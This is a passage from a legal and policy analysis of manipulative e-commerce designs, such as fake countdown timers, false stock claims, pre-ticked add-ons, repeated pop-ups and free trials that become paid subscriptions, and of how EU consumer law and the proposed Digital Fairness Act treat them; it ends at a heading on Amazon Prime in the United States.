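The boundary between online and offline is nonetheless awkward. A burger restaurant's ordering screen might show the large meal immediately and the small one only after a delay, just like the grocer's delivery page. If a court decided that a terminal in a restaurant was not an "online interface", Article 10 would not apply to it, and the Commission could not use its delegated power to ban the design there, even if it had banned the same design on the restaurant's app.

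## False stock claims, countdown timers and fake notifications

An authority that challenged the grocer's late delivery button would have to argue about how shoppers react, because everything on the page was correct. With an invented stock figure, a deadline that never arrives or a notification about nothing, the simpler question is whether the statement is true. The law on false statements is fairly settled, but it can be very hard for anyone outside a company to find out whether a statement is false.

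### How the messages work

A shop that wants an honest low-stock message connects its product page to its inventory database. When a customer picks a size and colour, the page looks up how many units are left and shows the number if it is below a threshold, such as five. A shop can fake the message without the database by typing "only 2 left" into the page as fixed text, or by having a script pick a random number between two and five for each visitor. A more careful shop stores the random number in the visitor's browser so that it doesn't change when the page reloads.

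The message hurries a customer who had meant to compare prices, and it may also make them think the jacket must be good because other people have been buying it.

A restarting timer is even easier to build. When a visitor arrives, a script sets a deadline 15 minutes ahead and displays the time remaining. When the time runs out, the script either sets a new deadline or removes the timer and leaves the price unchanged. Two people viewing the same offer at the same time can see different deadlines. The timer gives customers less time to look for a better price and distracts them while they search.

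Companies usually send fake notifications to bring people back to an app. The user's absence triggers them, rather than an event such as a friend's reply. For example, after three days without a visit, the company's server puts a red "1" on the app's icon. The user has to open the app to find out what it means, and may scroll past several advertisements before reaching the empty inbox.

Shops also show pop-ups such as "Anna from Lyon bought this 4 minutes ago". A script can make these up from lists of names and towns and a random number. Like a false stock claim, the pop-up suggests that the product is popular and may soon sell out.

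### Do people buy more?

In a 1975 experiment on scarcity by Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole, participants took a biscuit from a jar that held either ten or two. Those who took one from the jar of two rated it as more desirable and guessed a higher price, although they did not think it tasted better. Participants gave the highest ratings when they saw a full jar replaced by a nearly empty one and heard that other participants had taken the rest. A shop that displays "only 2 left" implies something similar, but the participants were rating free biscuits and did not have to spend money.

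The best evidence on spending comes from shops' own tests. In *What Works in E-Commerce* (2017), Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones analysed 6,700 online retail experiments in which shops showed a new feature to some visitors and not to others. Messages about low stock raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9%, messages about other customers' behaviour by 2.3%, and countdown timers by 1.5%. Both worked for Qubit, which sold such features to shops and so had an interest in finding that they worked. The analysis did not separate true messages from false ones.

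These effects are small and not universal. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) tested several dark patterns on American adults who were offered a data protection plan. Telling people they had to act quickly did not noticeably increase acceptance, but telling them others had accepted did. Urgency may do little to sell a product people did not want in the first place. It probably works better on someone who has already chosen a jacket and is wondering whether to look elsewhere.

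Even a small effect is worthwhile for a shop. A 2.9% increase brings in another €29,000 a month for one that sells €1 million of clothing in that time, and a false message costs almost nothing to add. Each customer might lose a few euros on a jacket that was cheaper elsewhere, which is rarely enough to make anyone complain.

### How often shops use them

The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports on a sweep, a coordinated check in which consumer authorities from 23 member states, Norway and Iceland examined 399 online shops selling goods such as textiles and electronics. They looked for three practices: fake countdown timers, designs that steer customers towards a particular choice, and hidden information. They found at least one in 148 shops, or 37%.

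About one in ten of the shops, 42 in total, used fake timers, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The shops were not a random sample of European retail, so the true share could be higher or lower. The sweep did not look for false stock claims or fake notifications. Consumer authorities have since accused the marketplace Temu of making false claims about limited supplies. After the sweep, national authorities were to contact the shops and have them remove the infringements, according to the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt.

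Arunesh Mathur and colleagues covered many more shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). They wrote a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to go through about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. It selected products, put them in the basket and went on to the checkout, saving the text it found. The researchers used software to group similar pieces of text, then read through the groups to find dark patterns.

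"Dark Patterns at Scale", a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites, found at least one dark pattern on about 11% of them. The European Commission's sweep of online shops put the share at 37%, but the two projects looked for different things, and the study's crawler could only detect dark patterns that appeared in text. The researchers regarded their figure as a minimum.

They also tried to establish which messages were false, with very uneven success.

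| Message | Sites showing it | Sites where the researchers found it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 361 | 140 |
| Notice of other customers' activity | 264 | 20 |
| Low-stock message | 581 | 17 |

Fake timers are easier to detect than fake stock claims, so these figures don't establish that shops lie about time far more often than about stock. Anyone can let a timer run out, reload the page and see whether the offer is still there. Researchers can spot an invented stock figure only if the script that generates it runs in the visitor's browser, where they can read the code. If the shop's server generates the fake number and sends it to the page, it looks exactly like a real one. The 17 sites are therefore the ones that left the evidence in public view, and nobody can tell from the crawl how many of the other 564 were honest.

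Investigators can learn a little more about stock claims from outside the shop. They can record the number every hour for a month, and a jacket that always has three left will look suspicious. They can also try to order six when the page shows five. An accepted order suggests the number is false, though the shop may be able to get more from a supplier. Fake notifications are even harder to study in bulk, because a researcher needs an account and a phone, has to leave the account unused for several days, and then has to establish that nothing happened to justify the badge.

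The crawl also found 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to shops as ready-made features. A small retailer may therefore have installed a sales plug-in without knowing where its numbers came from. The retailer would still be the trader showing a false message to consumers. But an authority that traced the plug-in could find hundreds of other shops with the same invented figures, which would be much more efficient than checking shops one by one.

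### The Fortnite timers

In a Dutch case, an authority acted against false timers in Fortnite, a free video game. Its developer, Epic Games, makes money by selling outfits, dances and other decorative items in the game's Item Shop. Players pay with V-Bucks, a virtual currency bought with real money. The shop's selection changes often, and its timers gave players the impression that an item or offer would soon be gone, even when it would not.

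In 2024 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) found that Epic had broken consumer law in its treatment of children. ACM objected to misleading timers, advertisements that directly exhorted children to buy, and unclear and complex offers that children had to assess under time pressure. It fined Epic a total of €1,125,000 for two violations and issued a binding instruction to end a third.

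The players' age mattered a great deal to ACM, which found that Epic had taken advantage of children's vulnerabilities, especially their impulsivity. It held that businesses must take extra care when they offer products to children. An adult may not care that an outfit will disappear in two hours, but a ten-year-old who believes this will have little time to ask a parent or work out what the V-Bucks cost, and may expect to be the only one of their friends without the outfit.

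Epic first filed an objection with ACM, the usual step in Dutch law before going to court, and then appealed to the District Court of Rotterdam. By then it had accepted ACM's findings on the timers but still contested other parts of the decision. On 14 January 2026 the court ruled that ACM was right to impose the fines and the binding instruction, as ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* reports. Dutch law allows a further appeal to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal.

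Epic probably chose not to fight over the timers because it had little to argue, rather than because point 7 of the UCPD blacklist bans false claims of limited availability. The blacklist also bans direct exhortations to children, and Epic did contest that part of the case. Whether an advertisement exhorts a child to buy is a matter of interpretation, whereas an item still on sale after its timer runs out is hard to explain away. One case can't prove this, but it suggests that a blacklist entry will save the most work where the facts are easy to check.

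The case also shows the limits of banning false statements. A game company can make a digital outfit scarce at will, which a shop cannot easily do with a jacket. The company could make every timer truthful by withdrawing each outfit when its timer reaches zero and bringing it back a month later. The child would feel the same pressure, but a blacklist entry on false deadlines would not apply.

Other parts of the DFA would do more to limit children's impulse purchases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 14 would require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in paid-for virtual currencies. In products aimed at minors, or that the trader knows minors use, these currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them. Many children would then be unable to buy a virtual outfit on impulse, whether or not its countdown timer was truthful.

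### What new entries would add

For timers, a new entry would add fairly little, because point 7 already bans the typical case. Point 7 does leave traders some room for argument. The claim must concern a "very limited time", which clearly covers 15 minutes but perhaps not a "final week" that keeps being extended. The trader must also have made the claim to get the consumer to decide immediately. And a shop could argue that a bare clock beside a price states nothing, though a court would probably reject this. An entry that simply banned timers with false deadlines would settle these points.

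An entry on false stock claims would change more, because the existing blacklist has no equivalent entry for quantities. Under the ban on misleading actions, a shop can use the experimental evidence in its defence. If a low-stock message raises revenue by only about 3%, most visitors presumably do what they would have done anyway, so the shop can argue that the message doesn't change the average consumer's decision. An authority could reply that the average-consumer test is not statistical, but without a blacklist entry it would have to make that argument in every contested case.

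It is unclear whether the UCPD blacklist already covers false purchase pop-ups. Since 2022 it has banned false consumer reviews and endorsements. A notice that Anna from Lyon bought a jacket might count as an endorsement, but a trader would point out that she has not expressed an opinion of it. The DFA's entry on fake notifications would close this gap only if it also covered false reports of what other people are doing.

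None of these entries would make an invented stock figure easier to detect. Article 12 of the UCPD helps a little by requiring member states to let courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader does not provide enough. An authority with reasonable grounds for suspicion can therefore challenge a stock figure without access to the shop's database. The DFA would presumably carry this power over with the rest of the UCPD's substance.

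BEUC went further and asked that businesses have to prove compliance whenever consumers report potential misconduct. This seems reasonable for stock figures, since only the shop has the records, but less so if a single unsupported complaint could oblige a small shop to reconstruct its inventory for a particular afternoon last year. A threshold, such as several complaints or a displayed stock figure that never changes, would avoid the worst cases.

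### When only two are left

A blacklist entry aimed at false stock claims would not ban true ones. If a shop has two jackets left and displays "only 2 left", the message may hurry a customer as much as a false one would, but it is also useful to someone who needs the jacket soon.

To prove that "only 2 left" was true, the shop would need a timestamped log of stock levels covering the moment the customer saw the message. The log would have to track each size and colour separately, since having 60 jackets in extra small does not make the message false for someone who has selected medium. The shop would also need to show that the page took its number from that inventory, which means keeping old versions of the code or a record of the messages displayed. If the log shows two jackets at 13:50 and the next sale at 14:20, a screenshot from 14:05 showing "only 2 left" is accurate.

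Even with good records, it may be unclear what "left" means. The shop might keep 400 jackets in a warehouse and release them to the website two at a time. The message would match the website's database, but most customers would feel cheated, and a court could well call the claim false. The case is harder if 300 more jackets are due the next morning, because there really are only two today. Under the UCPD, even factually correct information can be misleading if the overall presentation deceives people, so the shop might lose under that rule without breaching the blacklist.

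Hotel booking sites have the same problem, since a site may have one room left to sell while the hotel offers 20 more elsewhere. In 2019 Booking.com promised European consumer authorities that it would make clear when a message about the last available room referred only to its own platform. The equivalent for the jacket would be "2 left today, more expected tomorrow", which is accurate and removes most of the reason to hurry.

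Large retailers probably have most of these records already, because they need them to avoid selling the same item twice. A small shop that updates its stock by hand every evening does not, and the stock number it displays may be wrong by the next day even if nobody means to deceive. A blacklist entry that applied regardless of intent would cover that mistake too. Such a shop would be safer leaving out the number or adding the time of its last stock count.

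## Pre-ticked add-ons and repeated pop-ups

A train company can pre-tick the box for travel insurance, and an app can offer its paid plan every morning, without saying anything false, so checking stock logs won't expose these designs. The case against them depends on how people behave, so behavioural evidence matters more here than it does for a fake countdown.

### Why people leave the box ticked

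A buyer can untick an insurance box with one tap, but deciding whether to untick it means finding out what the policy covers and whether their bank card already covers the same thing. Someone whose train leaves in 20 minutes will probably not bother. Many buyers don't decide at all, because by the payment page they are looking for the total and the button to pay.

Some shoppers notice a pre-ticked box and take it as advice. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006) that people tend to read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. That is a sensible inference about an employer's pension scheme, but much less so about a seller who earns commission on a pre-ticked insurance policy.

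The best-known evidence on insurance comes from two American states that changed their car insurance rules. New Jersey made a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue the default, and about 20% of drivers paid for the full right. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and about 75% of drivers kept it rather than give it up for a lower premium. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported the comparison in 1993. They could not rule out differences between the two populations, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

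Defaults do not always work this well. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2019 and found that the effect varied a great deal from study to study. The average effect was substantial, and it was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

### Why repeated requests wear people down

A repeated pop-up reappears after each refusal and stops only when the user accepts. If a user has a 2% chance of accepting each prompt, whether through fatigue, a change of mind or an accidental tap, the chance that they have accepted at least once after *n* prompts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 18% after 10 prompts and just over 50% after 35. An app that shows the prompt at every launch can reach 35 within two weeks.

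Real users vary more than this. Some will never accept, and others will delete the app. But the prompts also make refusing more tiresome. If accepting is the only way to stop them, a user may reasonably agree to something they don't want, just to get on with what they opened the app to do.

### The data protection plan experiments

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested several kinds of pressure together. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults answered a survey about privacy and were then offered a data protection plan, which they believed was real. The plan was free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the offer.

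| Version | What refusing involved | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | Choosing "Decline" instead of "Accept" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Finding the refusal behind "Other options", while "Accept and continue (recommended)" was already selected; then rejecting the plan in loaded wording and giving a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same opening steps, then up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and a confusingly worded final question | 41.9% |

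The higher price did not noticeably reduce acceptance. People in the aggressive group were more likely to be angry and to abandon the survey, but even counting everyone who left as a refusal, that version had a far higher acceptance rate than the others. The mild version provoked little resentment, so it is the more attractive design for a company that wants to keep its customers. It also had a stronger effect on people with less education.

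These figures do not isolate the effect of the pre-selected button, because everyone who saw it also faced the other obstacles. The aggressive version also applied its pressure within a few minutes, whereas an app can spread its requests over months.

In a second experiment with nearly 4,000 people, the researchers tested the techniques separately. Hiding the cost in less prominent text roughly doubled acceptance. Making people work harder to refuse was also effective, and loaded wording had a moderate effect. The researchers later found that trick questions were also among the most effective designs.

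### Where later experiments disagree

In *Designing Consent* (2025), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin used a browser extension to randomly vary the cookie banners people saw during their ordinary browsing. Without any manipulation, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind an extra click strongly shifted users towards the options that were easier to reach, while purely visual changes had less effect. Many users closed the banner without choosing anything, so the default applied.

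An earlier experiment by Paul Graßl and colleagues (2021) seems to contradict this, since neither pre-selection nor obstruction noticeably raised agreement to cookies. But most of the 228 participants agreed whatever the design, which left little room for an increase. When a second experiment reversed the designs to favour privacy, pre-selection and obstruction both moved participants towards the privacy-friendly choice, but visual emphasis still had no noticeable effect. Few travellers set out to buy insurance, so a pre-ticked box at checkout has plenty of room to increase purchases.

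Researchers disagree more seriously about who is susceptible. Luguri and Strahilevitz had found that education mattered under mild pressure, but *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2025), by Amit Zac and colleagues, found only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. The newer result supports banning a design for everyone over protecting particular groups. The paper also found that dark patterns worked less well when people had to take a separate step to pay. A pre-ticked add-on has no such step, because the buyer is already entering a card number for the ticket.

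### What a buyer can reclaim today

A website might sell a train ticket for €58.00 with a pre-ticked insurance policy for €8.50. The payment page shows a total of €66.50 above a button marked "Order with obligation to pay", and the buyer presses it.

Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, pressing the button does not count as express consent to pre-ticked extras, even if the total included them. The buyer can therefore reclaim €8.50, and the ticket remains valid at €58.00. They do not have to prove that they overlooked the box, and the article does not provide for a deduction if the journey passed without incident.

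The EU's 2008 regulation on air services similarly requires optional extras for airline passengers to be opt-in. In 2012 the Court of Justice applied this rule to the travel site ebookers.com, which had pre-selected cancellation insurance. The court held that the rule applied even though a separate company provided the insurance.

Buyers have a clear right to a refund, but it does little to deter the train company. Suppose 5% of 100,000 buyers would tick an empty box and 30% would leave a ticked one alone. By pre-ticking the box, the company sells 25,000 extra policies and brings in €212,500. If one in 50 of those extra buyers asks for a refund, it pays back €4,250. National authorities can also penalise the practice, but only if somebody brings a case.

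The company could also try to avoid Article 22 by replacing the insurance with a pre-selected flexible ticket for €66.50, when the basic ticket is €58.00. It could then argue that the flexible ticket is the main product, so there is no extra payment to refund. A blacklist entry would add most to existing law if it covered any pre-selected choice that makes the consumer pay more, including a more expensive version of the product itself.

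Some shops add another product to the basket without using a pre-ticked box. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, connects this practice to Article 27 of the same directive, under which a consumer owes nothing for unsolicited goods and silence does not count as consent. The European Commission describes its accompanying changes to the directive as targeted amendments that would preserve consumer protection, so the right to a refund would presumably continue alongside any new ban.

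### The Planet49 ruling

The Court of Justice explained most fully what is wrong with pre-ticked boxes in a case that involved no payment. In 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online prize draw whose entry form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that would track entrants' browsing for advertising. The federation of German consumer organisations sued, and in October 2019 the Court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent.

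The Court reasoned that when a user leaves a pre-ticked box unchanged, nobody can tell in practice whether they agreed. They may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Consent under data protection law requires active behaviour, so the company could not rely on users' inaction. The Court applied the same rule whether or not the information in the cookies was personal data.

This reasoning fits the €8.50 policy well, but the ruling does not cover it. In Planet49, the court interpreted the rules on privacy and personal data, which require the company to show that the user consented. Under the general consumer rules, a company can still argue that a reasonably observant buyer would have seen the tick. Article 22 removes that defence for extra payments, and a blacklist entry could remove it for other paid defaults.

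Data protection authorities have since acted against several forms of pre-selection. *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns*, by Marta Beltrán of the Spanish authority, describes the first decision which that authority explicitly based on dark patterns. It penalised a site that had pre-ticked boxes and no single button for objecting to 130 companies' use of data. The Irish authority's €345 million fine against TikTok concerned, among other things, children's profiles that were public by default. These cases protect people's data, so they do little for someone who has overpaid for a ticket.

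### WhatsApp's new terms

In January 2021 WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), began showing users a notice asking them to accept new terms and a new privacy policy. After a public backlash, it moved the deadline from 8 February to 15 May. It said people who had not accepted would see increasingly persistent reminders and eventually lose some functions. Shortly after the deadline, it dropped the threat to remove functions.

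BEUC and eight of its members complained about WhatsApp's notifications to the Commission and the European network of consumer authorities in July 2021. They argued that the content, timing and recurrence of the notifications put undue pressure on users and impaired their freedom of choice. They also objected that the terms were too vague for people to understand what they were accepting. Users who refused the terms and left WhatsApp could not take their contacts' group chats with them, whereas refusing insurance involves no such loss.

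The authorities took the complaint up through the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network, in which national consumer authorities and the Commission deal jointly with cross-border cases. They wrote to WhatsApp in January 2022 and again that June. In March 2023 the Commission announced that WhatsApp had made commitments about future updates to its terms:

- to explain what it wanted to change and how this would affect users' rights;
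- to show the option to reject as prominently as the option to accept;
- to let users dismiss the notice or put off reading it, and to respect their choice by not sending recurring notifications.

These commitments would have resolved most of the complaint about pressure if WhatsApp had followed them in 2021. But they came about 20 months after the complaint and did nothing for people who had already given in to the pressure. Because the case ended in commitments, there was also no ruling on whether the original notifications were unlawful.

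### Why the old ban was an uncertain basis

An authority that wanted such a ruling would have looked at point 26 of the UCPD blacklist, which covers persistent and unwanted solicitations. In November 2021, the Court of Justice held that point 26 could apply to advertisements that a German electricity supplier had placed among the messages in people's e-mail inboxes, even though those people had opened their inboxes themselves. The ruling weakened the likely defence that users open the app themselves.

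Other difficulties remained. The electricity supplier was trying to sell something, while WhatsApp wanted users to accept its terms for a free service, which is not obviously a "solicitation". An inbox is also for private correspondence, so a court might think an advertisement there worse than a company's notice inside its own app. The advertisements in the German case appeared only three times. The Court said that they had to appear often and regularly enough to be persistent, and left the German courts to decide whether they had.

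Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD, nagging could fall under point 26, but Osborne Clarke observes that the guidance is not binding. Without point 26, an authority would have had to show that the notices were an aggressive practice. The DFA's express mention of continued use would make a transactional decision easier to identify, but the authority would still have to show how much pressure the notices exerted.

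The DSA was not much help either, since Beltrán found in 2026 that the Commission had still not issued any guidelines on repeated requests.

### How many requests are too many?

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act already limits some repeated requests. When a user refuses to let one of the largest platforms combine their personal data, the platform may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year. The French data protection authority recommends that websites remember a refusal of cookies for six months, and the Commission proposed the same period in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law.

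Someone who opens a music app 40 times a month could currently see 480 offers of the paid plan in a year. If the app repeated the offer only once a year, it would take more than three decades for the overall chance of acceptance to pass 50%, given the 2% chance assumed earlier.

The blacklist seems to take another approach. Domínguez de Olazábal describes the relevant practice as repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. On this reading, a trader could make the first offer freely but could not keep asking once the user had answered. This fits the WhatsApp case and avoids counting unrelated messages together. It also removes the argument about whether a pop-up is a solicitation by remote media.

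The entry leaves the meaning of "repeatedly" open, and traders would also dispute what counts as a decision. Many pop-ups offer only "Yes" and "Maybe later", so the user cannot refuse. If "Maybe later" did not count as a decision, apps could avoid the ban by leaving out the "No" button. A trader might also change the offer slightly. It could reasonably offer a music plan at €5.99 a month to someone who refused it at €10.99, but a new three-day discount every Monday looks like the same request at a different price.

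A fixed interval would settle most of these disputes. The rule could allow one repeat after six months, or earlier if the price or the service had changed substantially. But every app would then ask every six months, including those that would otherwise not have asked again. That still seems better than a blacklist entry that lets each court set its own interval.

Any limit would also need exceptions for messages that users must receive, such as a warning that a payment card has expired. The DFA itself could produce more prompts. Ströbele Romero reports that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the option to switch off addictive features will become a new "cookie banner" that people have to answer whenever they visit a site. Apps could avoid most of these repeated prompts by remembering the user's answer.

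Most repeated prompts waste a few seconds and irritate people, and the experiments measure neither effect. BEUC wanted EU law to protect consumers from unfair practices regardless of the harm they may cause. Under the general rules, the user who refuses 300 times and never pays is, oddly, the hardest to present as a victim of nagging, and BEUC's approach would avoid this.

### Shaming language and favoured buttons

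The Commission's 2025 consultation asked about several other designs that steer people without a false statement. Osborne Clarke's analysis lists them, among them confirm-shaming, which uses emotive or shaming language to press people towards a choice, and showing one option in a brighter colour or larger type. Neither has been confirmed as a blacklist entry.

Shaming language and highlighted buttons would both be difficult to ban outright. "No thanks, I don't care about my family" beside an insurance offer is plainly meant to shame. "No, I'll travel without insurance" is merely accurate, and "No, I'll take the risk" could be read either way. Nearly every shop highlights the button that continues a purchase, and this often helps people find their way. The experiments by Farronato, Graßl and their colleagues also suggest that visual emphasis has relatively little effect by itself.

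Data protection authorities have been stricter, usually when the option to refuse was both less prominent and hard to find. According to Beltrán, the Italian authority fined a digital marketing company €300,000 over banners with a prominent consent button and a small "continue without accepting" option outside the main box. The French authority gave several website publishers a month to correct banners that had unequal buttons or made refusing cumbersome. Both authorities could rely on the rule that consent to the use of personal data must be freely given. That rule does not apply to a shop selling insurance, so under consumer law a pale "No thanks" button would probably remain a matter for the DFA's general ban.

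The blacklist seems to cover the more effective technique, since Domínguez de Olazábal also names deliberately making it complicated to refuse. If the final text keeps the word "deliberately", authorities may have to prove intent, which Osborne Clarke considers difficult. They could start by counting steps. If accepting insurance takes one tap and refusing it takes four, the company would have to explain the three extra taps.

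## Free trials that become paid subscriptions

Counting taps also works for subscriptions, because many services require far more taps to cancel than to sign up. But the larger cost often comes earlier, when people forget that a free trial is about to end.

### Seven payments for two films

Suppose a woman signs up for a streaming service on 1 March to watch a film. The sign-up page clearly states that the first 30 days are free and that the service then costs €12.99 a month. She enters her e-mail address, a password and her card number and presses the order button, which takes about two minutes in all.

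A customer who starts a free trial that becomes a paid subscription owes nothing yet, but the service can charge her later without asking again. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term "negative option billing" for any sales term under which a customer's silence counts as consent to a charge.

She watches two films in the first week and then forgets about the service, which sends no reminder. It charges her €12.99 on 31 March and again at the end of every month. She notices in early September, after six payments totalling €77.94.

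The app has no option to cancel, so she logs in on the website and finds "End plan" at the bottom of the payment settings. The button opens a page of films she would miss, then an offer of three months at half price, then a questionnaire. She closes the questionnaire, thinking she has already cancelled. In October she discovers that she has paid a seventh time, bringing the total to €90.93 for the two films.

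The subscriber made six of the payments because she forgot about the subscription, and only one because of the cancellation process. A better cancel button would have saved her €12.99, while asking her at the end of the trial whether she wanted to continue would have saved her the whole amount. A better button would do more for someone who notices the first charge and then spends months trying to cancel.

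### The right to withdraw ends too early

EU consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. For a service, the period starts when they enter into the contract. The subscriber's right to withdraw therefore ended on 15 March, more than two weeks before she paid anything.

The Austrian consumer association VKI sued Sofatutor, a Berlin company whose learning platform for school pupils was free for 30 days and then became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. VKI argued that customers should get another 14 days to withdraw once the paid period began.

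In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that customers who take a free trial have only one right to withdraw, as long as the trader told them clearly and explicitly at the outset that they would have to pay after the trial. The right lets people examine something they ordered at a distance, and a customer who knows the later price can do that from the start. Customers who knew about the charge but forgot it therefore get no second right to withdraw. If the trader did not make the later payment clear, the customer gets a new right to withdraw after the free period.

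Streaming and gaming customers commonly waive their 14-day right of withdrawal before they enter into the contract, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

Since 19 June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal button, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It must be easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period. After the customer confirms the withdrawal, the trader must send an acknowledgement with the date and time. The button makes the right to withdraw much easier to use but does not extend the withdrawal period, so it would not have helped the subscriber by September.

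She needed to cancel, which ends a contract for the future, whereas withdrawing undoes it from the beginning. Germany has required a separate cancellation button since 2022, but EU law has no general equivalent. *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026) points out that German consumers will have to make do with the withdrawal and cancellation buttons for now. Under the UCPD, a court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers, among other things, whether the trader has put onerous or disproportionate barriers in the way of ending a contract. But the directive does not expressly ban every such barrier, as Inside Privacy observes, so an authority would have to argue about whether a page of films, a discount and a questionnaire are too much.

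### What the DFA would require at each step

Article 20 of the proposal would require companies to send a reminder before a free trial becomes a paid contract and to get the customer's active acceptance of the change, according to *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid* (Nordqvist, 2026). For example, a streaming service could apparently still ask a trial subscriber for her card number on 1 March, but it would have to write to her in late March and get her agreement before charging her.

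The effect depends on what counts as active acceptance. Pressing a button that reads "Start paid plan, €12.99 a month" clearly would. But the service might prefer to interrupt a film on day 29 with a large "Keep watching" button and the price in small type below. Pressing that button is also an action, but the subscriber may not have meant to agree to pay. Parliament and Council could avoid the problem by requiring the same kind of label as on an order button.

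It is also unclear whether accepting the paid subscription would give the customer a new right to withdraw. Sofatutor involved a single contract with a free phase and a paid one. If the paid contract were formed only when the customer accepted it, as Busch and colleagues describe the proposal, the case for another 14-day withdrawal period would be stronger. The Act should settle this, or someone will have to take the question to court again.

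Busch, who otherwise supports the rule, wants it to cover trials at a token price too. Without that change, the streaming service could charge €1 for the first month and then silently move everyone to €12.99. The DFA's anti-circumvention rule might apply to a company that replaced its free trial with a €1 trial the week the law took effect, but it would be much harder to use against one that had always offered a cheap first month. Freshfields reports that in a survey for the Commission's Fitness Check, 40% of consumers reported unexpected price increases after a promotion because the trader's information was unclear. Parliament and Council could cover most token-price trials by applying Article 20 to any introductory price below, say, a quarter of the regular one.

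The proposal requires much less for later renewals. Bergmann says the company would have to send a notice before every automatic renewal, but the contract would continue if the customer did nothing. This would work well for an annual plan, where one e-mail could save someone €79, but a monthly subscriber would get 12 notices a year and probably stop reading them by the third.

Some countries already require such reminders. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres that help people with cross-border complaints, describes two examples:

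- In France, the trader must inform the consumer between one and three months before the renewal.
- In Italy, the trader must send a written reminder at least 30 days before, and a consumer who does not get one may end the contract after the renewal without penalty.

Neither timetable suits a contract that renews every month. A reminder twice a year, or after 60 days without use, would be more helpful, and a streaming service can easily tell who has stopped watching. The Italian penalty would also be worth copying, because a trader has little reason to send reminders if there is no penalty for failing to do so.

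The European Commission proposes a termination button for online subscriptions, cancellation in a few clicks and a right to reach a human. An app could no longer send subscribers to a website to search through payment settings. However, "a few" is open to interpretation, and a service might still show subscribers a half-price offer after they press the button and before the contract ends. One such offer is arguably useful because some people want the discount, but a second is harder to defend. The right to reach a human should help with billing errors, provided that nobody has to phone to cancel.

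### Which of these are blacklist entries?

The main subscription rules appear to be obligations separate from the blacklist. Bergmann counts 62 banned practices in the proposal, ten of them dark patterns, and describes the trial, renewal and cancellation rules separately. The closest known dark pattern entry bans deliberately making it complicated to refuse. This might cover cancelling, since someone who cancels is refusing to go on paying, but the entry may apply only to people who turn down an offer.

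Bergmann also lists as a banned practice charging more at the end of a booking than the price first shown. This would cover hidden charges such as a service fee that appears on the last page. The ban probably belongs in another part of the annex, and it would not help the streaming subscriber, who saw the correct price on the first day.

| Practice | What the DFA would do | Likely kind of rule | What an authority would have to prove |
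|---|---|---|---|
| Silent conversion of a free trial | Require a reminder and active acceptance | Separate obligation (Article 20) | A charge without a reminder or without acceptance |
| Silent renewal | Require a notice each time | Separate obligation | A renewal without a notice |
| Long cancellation path | Require a termination button and a short path | Separate obligation | A missing button, or more steps than the rule allows |
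| Refusal made complicated | Ban it | Blacklist entry | A design that fits the wording, perhaps including intent |
| Booking that ends up dearer | Ban it | Blacklist entry, probably outside the dark patterns part | The first and last prices shown |

A separate obligation could be easier to enforce than an outright ban if Article 20 is in Chapter III, where any breach would be unfair in itself. It almost certainly is, because that chapter includes Article 10 and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog counts nearly twenty new obligations in it.

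An inspector could then test a service with a new account and a payment card. If the service charged the card €12.99 on day 31 and the inspector had accepted nothing, the card statement and account record would prove nearly the whole case. By contrast, the authority might need internal e-mails to prove that a company deliberately made refusal complicated.

The difference also matters to the subscriber. If no paid contract existed, she could demand her €90.93 back on that ground, without showing that the company had behaved unfairly. ADSLZone's *Adiós a cobrarte por sorpresa después de una prueba gratuita* (2026) similarly describes the rule as meaning that a consumer who gets no warning does not have to pay.

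### Amazon Prime in Europe

Amazon Prime, a subscription for faster delivery and video, is the best-documented case of a service that took more steps to cancel than to join. In January 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council published *You Can Log Out, but You Can Never Leave*, which followed the cancellation process screen by screen. The council found complicated menus, skewed wording, confusing choices and repeated attempts to change people's minds. In April 2021 BEUC, the Norwegian council and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue complained to the Commission.

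The Commission and national authorities raised the matter with Amazon, which first relabelled some buttons and shortened the text. On 1 July 2022 the Commission announced that Amazon would let people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area cancel in two clicks, using a prominent button, on both computers and phones.

This was a good result for anyone who wanted to cancel after that date, and it took only about 15 months. But Amazon paid no fine, the commitment did not provide refunds for earlier subscribers, and no court decided whether the old path had been unlawful. The strongest argument for a general rule on cancellation is that the two-click promise bound only Amazon, so other companies could keep their questionnaires until an authority acted against them.

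### Amazon Prime in the United States

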